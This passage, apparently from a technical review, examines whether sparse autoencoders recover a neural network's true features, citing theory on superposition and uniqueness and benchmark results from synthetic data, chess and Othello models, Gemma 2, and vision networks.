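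1. Activation vectors are linear sums of features, each with a single direction.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. Under these conditions the sparse solution is unique.
4. Training finds it.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this argument and acknowledge several of its gaps.

### Curved features and missing combinations

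Klindt and colleagues tested whether features add up by comparing images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. In a vision transformer, the sum of the vectors for the separate images was close to the vector for the combined image. Over ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the combined vector than the two separate vectors were to each other. The raw pixels showed no such effect.

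To explain this, they cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, similar to the earlier result that a classifier recovers the variables behind its data up to a linear map. But the theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, so it doesn't cover superposition, the case where dictionary learning is supposed to help.

Simply adding feature directions also loses information that some tasks need. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square has the same four features as a picture of a red triangle and a blue square: "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square". If the layer only added the directions for these features, both pictures would have the same activation vector. A network that can tell them apart needs something more, perhaps a direction for "blue triangle", which makes it harder to say which features are basic.

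Curved features are a more direct challenge. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent weekdays, months and years as circles. According to Shi and colleagues, swapping activations in the planes of these circles changed the models' answers on two tasks with fixed sentence templates, so the models use the circles.

No single latent in a dictionary can represent a circle. Given enough latents, the dictionary can assign one direction to each of the seven days, so that each day activates only one latent and is reconstructed perfectly. But the code doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. To see that, one has to compare the dictionary directions. If a quantity varies continuously around a circle, the dictionary has to cut the circle into arcs, and where it cuts depends on how many latents it has. Shi and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a dictionary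 splits up a curve that a language model uses for counting.

One reply is that the circle may be a by-product of ordinary features, like the circle of months in the word experiment by Prieto and colleagues, though this is still in dispute. Klindt and colleagues reply instead that compressed sensing has extensions to curved sets, so recovery could remain feasible. That may be right in principle, but a standard SAE doesn't use those extensions and represents features only as straight directions. So the premise probably holds for many features and fails for some, and we can't tell which from a good reconstruction.

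### Dense components and what the residual hides

Recovery also gets harder as more features become active. By the compressed-sensing formula from earlier, 100 active features out of a million would take about 920 dimensions, and 500 would take about 3,800.

An SAE can't test this premise, because it returns a sparse code whatever the data look like. Sun and colleagues found that SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 have latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, and that many of these come in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the pairs from the SAE's loss, so a pair may not represent two opposed concepts in the model.

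Suppose a layer has one dimension and its value is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single latent with direction 1 needs an offset of −1, since its activation can't be negative, and the average activation is then 1. Two latents with directions 1 and −1 can use an offset of 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. So splitting one dense variable into two halves lowers the loss. For a variable that is at its minimum more than half the time, the best offset is that minimum, and a single latent gives the lowest loss. Dorrell proves that one or two latents are always enough in one dimension. This also explains why the dense latents are never active more than 50% of the time.

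Other dense structure never enters the dictionary. For a single direction with a true value of x, the loss (x − z)² + 2λz is lowest at z = x − λ if x is larger than λ, and at z = 0 otherwise. Anything smaller than λ therefore stays in the residual, the difference between h and its reconstruction. Likewise, once a dictionary is at an optimum where every residual has length at most λ, adding a direction cannot lower the loss. A hundred perpendicular components of size 0.05 have a combined length of 0.5, so a dictionary with λ = 0.5 could omit all of them, even if the network depended on them.

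Dorrell's conditions also allow an optimal dictionary to leave out strong components, such as a feature that varies widely while each latent is off. A low reconstruction error means that little variance is missing, but the missing variance may still matter.

### When the sparse solution is unique

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish two questions. The first is whether each vector has only one sparse code when the right dictionary is known. The second is whether only one dictionary is possible when only the vectors are known.

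A code with at most k active entries is the only such code that gives h if no set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly dependent. If two different codes z and z′ gave the same h, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary would map it to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. This limits the damage from noise and can guarantee that the L1 solution is the right one. Random directions satisfy it with high probability at the compressed-sensing width given earlier.

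The triangle dictionary fails this test for k = 2, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. It worked above only because feature values couldn't be negative. If they could, h = (1.5, 0.87) would have a second code with two active entries, (1, 0, −1). Its L1 norm is 2, lower than the true code's 3, so minimizing the L1 norm would select the wrong code.

Nobody has checked such conditions for the true features of a large trained network, since nobody knows what those features are. There is some reason to doubt that they hold, because word directions clustered by meaning in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, and nearly parallel directions are the hardest to tell apart.

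Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that the dictionary itself is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its directions, if the codes are sparse and varied enough. Scaling is arbitrary because a longer direction with a proportionally smaller code gives the same result. The codes must vary because if two features always appear together at equal strength, the data contain only the sum of their directions. As Zhao notes, reconstruction can't separate such features without further assumptions.

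These theorems show that an exact sparse explanation is unique, but not that it minimizes an SAE's loss. Shi and colleagues review several results on this point. Chen and colleagues proved recovery for one SAE variant under a particular model of how activations arise. But Cui and colleagues solved for the optimum of an SAE and found that it recovers the true features only under very strict sparsity. Tang and colleagues showed that the objectives of SAEs and some related methods don't determine a unique dictionary.

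Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about where the activations come from. Sparse, independent features easily meet these conditions, which supports the recovery argument, but nested features don't. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate latents. It has to rearrange them into latents that exclude each other, such as "labrador" and "dog, but not labrador".

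Dorrell checked an SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small and found no nested pair among 3,700 latents, about 14 million comparisons. When he ran the same SAE on French, German or computer code, which it hadn't been trained on, he did find nested pairs. The loss rules out nested latents, so a well-trained SAE would lack them even if GPT-2 had a hierarchy of concepts.

What a dictionary identifies as a feature also depends partly on how many latents it has. If two latents are active for one vector, a new latent pointing in that vector's direction can reconstruct it with less total activation. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary therefore has a direction for every data point, which makes it a list of the data.

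### What a one-step encoder can find

Even if the premises so far hold and the true features are the unique optimum, an SAE with the right dictionary may still be unable to compute the right codes.

In the triangle example, suppose any two features can be active together. To read the first feature exactly when the second is also active, its row of U must have a dot product of 1 with D₁ and 0 with D₂. To read it exactly when the third is active, the same row must also have a dot product of 0 with D₃. The three directions add up to zero, so a row with dot products of 0 with D₂ and D₃ also has a dot product of 0 with D₁, and no row can meet all three conditions. A solver that works on each vector separately does not have this limitation.

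This weakness can stay hidden during training. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The row (1, 0.58) then reads feature 1 perfectly, because its dot product with D₂ is 0 and its dot product with D₃ is −1, which the ReLU removes when feature 1 is absent. If features 1 and 3 later occur together at strength 1, the reading is 1 − 1 = 0, because the encoder has learned to rely on which features occurred together in training.

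Barin-Pacela and colleagues held back combinations in this way in larger synthetic datasets and found that SAEs did fail on them. With the true dictionary, a step-by-step solver led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With an SAE's learned dictionary, the same solver did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. Most of the error therefore came from the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong. Classical dictionary learning found better directions with up to a few hundred features, but it also failed with thousands.

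The encoder may be part of why the dictionary is bad, since an SAE trains the two together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive this effect for an encoder that reuses the dictionary and has no constants. Its active latents are z = Dᵀh, where D now contains only the active directions. The best code for those directions satisfies DᵀDz = Dᵀh. Both equations can hold only if DᵀDz = z, and if the codes vary enough, this forces DᵀD to be the identity matrix. Directions that are active together must then be perpendicular. If the true directions overlap, as in the triangle, this creates pressure during training to move the learned directions away from the true ones. Constants and a separate encoder relax this pressure, as Costa and Tolooshams confirmed with SAEs for a small language model.

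On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that one-step SAEs tended to learn nearly perpendicular directions. Their matching-pursuit version learned directions that overlapped more, but those it used for any one image overlapped little. It reconstructed an image by starting with a shape like a whole digit and then adding pen strokes. Its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-step SAEs levelled off.

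Interpretability may not need a better encoder, however. Shi and colleagues discuss an argument that the one-step encoder's limits are a virtue. Like that encoder, a network's next layer begins with a linear map, usually followed by a simple nonlinearity, so the network may not be able to use a feature that only an elaborate solver can recover. No one has tested this directly. If true, it would justify ignoring some features, but not learning the wrong directions.

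Training can also stop short of the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) fitted 200 SAEs to artificial data with known features, some of them nested. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. None merged the nested features either, although in theory an SAE at the optimum would merge them.

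### XOR in a sparse code

An SAE is itself a nonlinear layer, which creates a problem when using it to test the superposition account of depth. The earlier XOR example illustrates this problem, since a linear probe for XOR fails on the layer with two neurons, x₁ and x₂, even though the layer has no superposition.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs all four inputs, with the offset at zero. The input (1, 1) needs both latents at strength 1, so its L1 norm is 2. Now add a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), which points straight at (1, 1). One latent at strength 1.41 is enough to reconstruct that input, so the penalty is lower:

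| Input | Code with two directions | L1 norm | Code with three directions | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

In the code with three latents, z₁ + z₂ equals XOR exactly, so XOR has become linearly separable. This happened only because the penalty is lower when the combination has its own direction. A limit on the number of active latents also favors this code, since the combination then uses one latent instead of two.

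A one-step encoder can compute this code:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), z₃ = ReLU(1.41 × (x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

The first two latents are the toy layer from the beginning, which also made XOR readable, so the SAE has done the computation that the network had not yet done.

The result also holds when the offset c is learned. If the four inputs are equally common, the offset with the lowest loss is (0.5, 0.5), the point with the smallest average distance to the inputs. Four directions then point from c to the four inputs, each input activates a single latent at strength 0.71, and XOR is again a sum of two latents.

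In practice, this is more likely the more often the combination occurs. The third direction saves 0.59 each time both features are active. If each is active on one input in ten, independently of the other, the average saving is 0.0059 per input. If each is active on one in a hundred, the average saving is 0.000059, and a dictionary with a limited number of latents would probably save more by using one for something else.

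Suppose that a linear probe has trouble reading "dog" from an early layer but reads it easily from that layer's sparse code. The layer may have stored "dog" in superposition, with interference that the SAE removed. Or it may have stored only some components of "dog", which the SAE combined. A linear probe on the code is equivalent to a probe on the original layer with one hidden layer, the SAE's encoder, which can compute new concepts even though it was trained without labels.

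If the sparse code z reconstructs the layer's activations h exactly, h is a linear function of z. Any linear probe on h can then be rewritten as a linear probe on z that gives the same answers, so the best probe on z must do at least as well as the best probe on h. A fairer comparison would also train a probe on a hidden layer with random weights and the same width as z, to measure how much of the gain comes from having extra nonlinear coordinates.

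In the XOR example, the third direction is the sum of the other two, rescaled to length 1. A latent whose direction is close to the sum of two others may likewise exist only because it makes the code sparser. But a network that does compute the combination could represent it along that same direction, and activation vectors from that one layer may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

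## Tests of whether dictionaries recover a model's own features

Researchers can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether a dictionary has found the network's own features, so they test dictionaries in cases where they know at least part of the right answer. They can build artificial activation vectors from directions they chose, or study a network trained on a board game, where the moves determine what is on every square. They can also check whether a trained dictionary does better than one with random directions.

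### Planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation vector by summing about 20 of these directions, with strengths near 1. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match how the data was made. They measured recovery by the cosine between a true direction and the nearest latent's direction, which is their dot product when both have length 1.

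BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the first latents have to reconstruct the input on their own. The BatchTopK SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with only 3 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

An explained variance of 0.67 is little evidence here that a dictionary has recovered the planted features. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with a given vector, but the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If 20 such steps did equally well, they would leave 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length. With a solver that picks directions one at a time, a dictionary of random directions could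 therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance without containing any planted features.

The reason TopK succeeded is less clear. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The stricter rule was no better a match for the data, because the number of active features varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only BatchTopK could have adapted to that variation.

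TopK's advantage also shrank when some features were much more common than others. When frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, all four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all activations here, so a dictionary can reconstruct well while missing most of the less common ones.

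In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with more of the structure that real features probably have. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies of nested features, like "dog" and "labrador". The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real networks also have more features than a dictionary has latents.

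None of the five kinds of SAE they trained recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best directions despite reconstructing poorly. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which handled the triangle example well, used chance overlaps between features to improve their reconstructions without learning the true directions. This fits the calculation above, since picking directions one at a time is a good way to reconstruct almost anything.

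These tests do not yet show which kind of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues tried their four kinds on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last, with an average cosine of 0.31 between planted features and their nearest latents, against 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two groups scored recovery differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

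### Chess and Othello

Networks trained on board games allow a partial check of a dictionary, because some of the features they should represent are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used the eight-layer Othello network of Li and colleagues and a chess network of the same design, trained on lists of moves from human games. For each game, they trained more than 500 SAEs on the 512-dimensional residual stream after the sixth layer.

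For each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", they searched for the single latent that detected it best. They scored a latent by its F1, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the property holds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average of the best F1 scores over all properties is the dictionary's coverage. A second score, board reconstruction, allows many latents to contribute. It predicts a property whenever any latent that had at least 95% precision for it on 1,000 other games is active. The best scores for the pieces on each square were:

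| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a separate comparison in the same paper, the SAEs score lower on chess, with 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but they trail the probes in both comparisons.

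Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise for the knight but misses it whenever the pawn is elsewhere. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.3, its F1 would be 0.46, close to the average for chess. Together, such latents can recover the board even though none of them individually stands for "knight on f3".

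A high board score can also wrongly suggest that a layer represents the board. A dictionary for the chess network's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52. When Karvonen and colleagues stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so the place in the move list is enough to guess much of the board.

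### Failed dictionaries and the superposition hypothesis

None of these failures is evidence against superposition. In the synthetic tests, the features are in superposition by construction, so a dictionary's failure to find them is a failure of the method. A finding that no decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions would be evidence against superposition in that layer.

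The chess results may even be evidence of superposition. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 properties, of which at most 32 can hold at once. A few are impossible, such as a pawn on the first rank, but more than 700 remain, and the linear probes predict them from 512 dimensions with an average F1 of 0.98. Superposition could store this kind of sparse information, but the results don't prove that it does, because F1 measures yes-no decisions rather than recovered values, and the network might not give each property its own direction.

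Othello has only 128 such properties, which could all have perpendicular directions in 512 dimensions, but coverage was about the same as for chess. Crowding among the board properties is therefore unlikely to be the main reason single latents match them so poorly.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason may be splitting, in which a dictionary divides a feature between several latents. Suppose texts about the weather add (1, 0) to the activation vector, and rain adds a further (0, 0.5) and snow a further (0, −0.5). A dictionary with one latent learns the direction (1, 0). That latent is active on every weather text and leaves a squared error of 0.25. A dictionary with two latents can learn (0.89, 0.45) for rain and (0.89, −0.45) for snow. It reconstructs every text exactly with one active latent, but neither latent represents the weather in general.

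If rain and snow are equally common, a latent for either one has perfect precision for "weather" but a recall of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Adding the two latents still recovers the information easily. Splitting therefore lowers scores on tests that look for a single latent more than on a linear probe of the whole code.

Absorption is harder to notice. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, illustrate it with the features "math" and "algebra", following earlier work by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose texts about mathematics have the vector (1, 0) and algebra adds (0, 1). Algebra always involves mathematics, so algebra texts have the vector (1, 1). As in the XOR example, the sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs (1, 1). If the algebra latent takes that direction, the mathematics latent does not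 activate on any algebra text.

Dorrell's result about nested features, where "dog" turned into "dog, but not labrador", describes the same effect at the optimum of the loss. Because of this effect, the examples that activate a latent can be misleading. Everything that activates the mathematics latent is about mathematics, so a person would label the latent "mathematics" and have no reason to suspect that it misses algebra. Anyone who used it to monitor the network for mathematics would therefore miss texts about algebra.

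To measure how often latents fail to activate on inputs they should respond to, Tian and colleagues gave a language model examples that activated a latent, asked the model to write similar texts, and checked whether the latent was active on them. They tested a dictionary with about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

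Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. The share of unreliable latents could be higher in the whole dictionary, because the test excluded the many latents that were too rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Latents in wider dictionaries were less reliable on average. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the test does not identify the cause.

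### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. A shortage of latents is enough to cause this. Suppose a layer has three equally common features at right angles, only one is active at a time, and the dictionary has two latents. Learning any two features and ignoring the third gives the lowest loss. If one run learns features 1 and 2 while another learns 2 and 3, they agree on only half of their latents.

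Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured the agreement between two dictionaries by pairing their directions one to one to make the cosines as large as possible, then averaging the absolute values of those cosines, so identical dictionaries score 1. The paper cites earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as little as 30% of their features between runs. But Song and colleagues found an agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations, so the instability depends partly on the SAE's design.

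The same researchers planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and compared the learned directions with the true ones. TopK scored 0.97. A standard SAE scored 0.63, barely above the 0.6 or so that two unrelated random dictionaries would score in so few dimensions. Agreement between runs followed the same trend as agreement with the true features, so it is a useful check when the true features are unknown.

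A dictionary that is stable across training runs can still be wrong. The loss rewards absorption, so every run could learn the same mathematics latent that doesn't activate on algebra.

### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on the twelfth layer of a real language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and compared them with three controls. The first control had fixed random dictionary directions and a trained encoder. The second could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the directions and the thresholds.

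For the BatchTopK design with an average of 160 active latents, the results were:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy is for concepts such as a text's language or topic, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of the many latents will match a concept by chance, so the small gaps in this column show that the test is weak.

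The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test in which researchers try to change one fact without affecting others. They might copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping the model will place Paris in Japan but still identify its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

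The fully trained dictionary scored 0.22 above that baseline and the one with fixed random directions only 0.05 above it, so learning the directions clearly mattered here. In a later layer of the same model, and in a layer of Llama 3, the controls came close to the fully trained dictionaries, but those dictionaries hardly succeeded themselves, scoring only 0.51 to 0.53.

The dictionary whose directions stayed near random ones did as well at editing as the fully trained one. It also did almost as well on interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90), which was tested by having one language model describe a latent from its examples and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. However, a latent can learn a great deal about a feature while staying near its random starting direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with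 any one direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the largest possible learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68, so the test does not require accurate directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

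### Random weights

Another control randomises the network instead of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. This is possible because such a network still receives real text, and its residual stream still carries the identity of each token. A latent for a particular word can therefore be interpretable without reflecting anything the network learned.

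The board games show how much this matters for particular concepts. For the pieces on each square, randomising the chess network's weights reduced coverage from 0.48 to 0.11, so most of the score depended on training. Other properties of the position gave a mixed picture:

| Property | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 |
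| The player still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player could give check next move | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The score for the queen is 0.96, only slightly above the random-weight score of 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. Averaging the random-weight score over many concepts can therefore hide those for which training made almost no difference.

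### Comparisons with supervised methods

If the goal is to detect a concept that already has labels, an SAE has to compete with a linear probe trained on those labels. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two and found that SAEs did worse than ordinary supervised probes, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A version of their test with 113 datasets is now part of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. There, a probe on one latent of a Gemma Scope dictionary averages 76% accuracy, and a probe on five latents averages 80%, as reported by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

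A probe trained for one concept unsurprisingly detects it better than a dictionary trained without labels. The result still matters because superposition was supposed to be the reason dense activations are hard to read. If a probe on the dense vector works better than the sparse code, the code has not made these concepts easier to read. But this does not show that the layer lacks superposition, since a linear probe with a cutoff can detect a rare feature despite interference.

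The benchmark AxBench produced similar results for steering, which means changing activations to influence a model's output. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the choice of latents partly explained the SAEs' poor performance. AxBench had relied on descriptions that a language model wrote for each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and then discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the output.

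They steered the model by holding a chosen latent at a fixed high value while it wrote. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignored the concept scored 0. With the new selection, SAEs came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights, but did worse than prompting.

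So part of the original gap came from poor labels rather than poor directions. However, the method now needs labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best remaining matches between latents and tags, and chose a separate strength for each. Their results show that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary will have a good latent for every concept a user might want.

An inconsistent steering effect does not prove that a latent's direction is wrong, because even a correctly recovered feature might not steer reliably. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. A latent involved in copying, for example, may always support the same operation, but the word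 to copy differs between texts, so removing the latent lowers the score of a different word in each. Latents connected with facts about cities had more regular effects, but these usually still varied along several directions.

### Removing a bias with latents

The best case for dictionaries is a problem that lacks the right labels. Suppose that in a set of biographies every doctor is male and every nurse is female. A classifier can learn to distinguish the professions by gender alone, and it will then fail on female doctors and male nurses. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handles worst, could be close to zero. Balancing the data, as in the example with age and illness, is impossible because the biographies contain neither group.

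With a dictionary, a person can instead look at the latents that influence the classifier, decide which of them concern gender and not profession, and switch those off. Marks and colleagues developed this method and, according to Karvonen and colleagues, showed that a person could change how a classifier generalises by editing the features it used. The method needs latents that separate gender from profession well enough for a person to recognise them and for the rest of the classifier to work after they are removed. The dictionary can still lack some features or have inexact directions.

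SAEBench automates this test by using a ranking instead of a person to select the latents. It trains a deliberately biased probe, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that this score is a poor guide to a dictionary's quality. When the test removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained. With 10 removed, they still fell for two of four SAEs. On synthetic data with known features, scores from removing many latents correlated negatively with how well the dictionary matched those features. These results undermine the automated test as a way to rank dictionaries, but they don't contradict the original demonstration, in which a person judged what each latent meant before removing it.

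## Evidence from vision models

Researchers have measured the effect of depth most thoroughly in networks that classify images, and many of these measurements build on an idea from neuroscience. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked how the brain recognises a face whose position, size, pose and lighting keep changing. They treated each image on the retina as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries signals from the eye to the brain. When the face turns, the point moves along a curve. All the points that one face can produce form a curved surface, called its object manifold.

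Two manifolds are tangled when no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox generated 120-by-120-pixel images of two model faces, and even with only mild variation in pose, position, size and lighting, the two faces' manifolds were badly tangled. The manifolds did not cross, so the images contained enough information to tell the faces apart, but in a format that a linear readout can't use. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled together. In their account, successive areas of the visual system gradually untangle the manifolds. In monkeys, linear classifiers could tell an object's category from activity in the last of these areas less than 300 milliseconds after the image appeared.

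Tangling does not require superposition. Imagine a retina of four pixels in a ring. Object A lights up two neighbouring pixels, and object B lights up two opposite ones:

- A: (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1)
- B: (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1)

Both sets average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so any linear readout has the same average value for A as for B. It therefore can't be above a cutoff for every image of A and below it for every image of B. Four added neurons, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels, can separate the sets if each computes ReLU(sum of the pair − 1). For each image of A, exactly one neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0. For each image of B, all four output 0. The sum of their outputs is therefore 1 for A and 0 for B, wherever the object is.

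A convolutional network works in much the same way. It applies the same small filter at every position, then a ReLU, then pooling, which combines the outputs from nearby positions. In the ring example, as with XOR, the only obstacle is a missing computation.

### Probes on Inception v3 and ResNet-50

The claim that linear separability rises steadily with depth goes back to Alain and Bengio. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over the whole grid of positions, so that a probe received one number per channel. Block by block, the probes' errors on the ImageNet classes were:

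| Part of the network | Channels | Error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error rises only once, from 76% to 77%, at a point where the number of channels doubles. The largest drop, from 51% to 41%, also comes at a doubling.

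Pooling makes the early layers look worse than they are. If Alain and Bengio pooled the pixels too, the probe at the input received only the average red, green and blue of each photograph. In an early block, pooling keeps the amount of each kind of edge but discards where the edges were. Part of the early error therefore comes from discarding information spread across positions rather than from features overlapping at any one position.

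The 17 probes on Inception v3 each used 1,000 randomly chosen activations. That was about a quarter of the activations in a layer with about 4,000, but less than half a percent of those in a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this favours the smaller layers. They show the probes' errors as colours, without numbers, and the colours change smoothly from high error to low.

Some of the improvement with depth doesn't depend on training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. Depth doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. After training, probes detected no useful signal in the skipped half.

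### Manifold capacity

A probe measures how well a layer separates one set of labels, but Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used a measure that doesn't depend on particular labels. It is based on whether a flat boundary can put every image of every object on the correct side when each object is assigned at random to one of two groups. In a layer with N neurons, such a boundary almost always exists for fewer than αN objects and almost never for more, where α is the layer's capacity.

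In three simple cases the theory gives the capacity exactly:

- If each object always produces the same activation vector, α is 2. Cover's count has the same threshold: ten points in four dimensions were separable for exactly half of their labellings.
- If each object is a set of M unrelated points, α is 2/M.
- If each object fills a flat space of D dimensions that extends without limit, α is 1/(D + 1/2).

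A layer of 4,096 neurons could therefore separate 8,192 single points, but only about 8 classes of 1,000 unrelated images each. It could separate about 51 flat manifolds of 80 dimensions, or 200 of 20 dimensions.

Real manifolds fall between these cases. Cohen and colleagues describe each manifold by its anchor points, which lie on the manifold or between points on it and determine where the separating boundary has to go. These points shift as the other objects and their labels change. The manifold's radius is the size of this variation relative to the distance between objects, and its dimension is the number of directions over which the variation spreads.

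Both numbers matter, because spreading the same variance over more directions makes separation harder. *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) reports that the capacity for ellipsoidal manifolds depends only on the sum of the standard deviations along their axes. One axis with a standard deviation of 1 has the same total variance as four axes with 0.5 each, but the four standard deviations add up to 2 instead of 1, so the capacity is lower.

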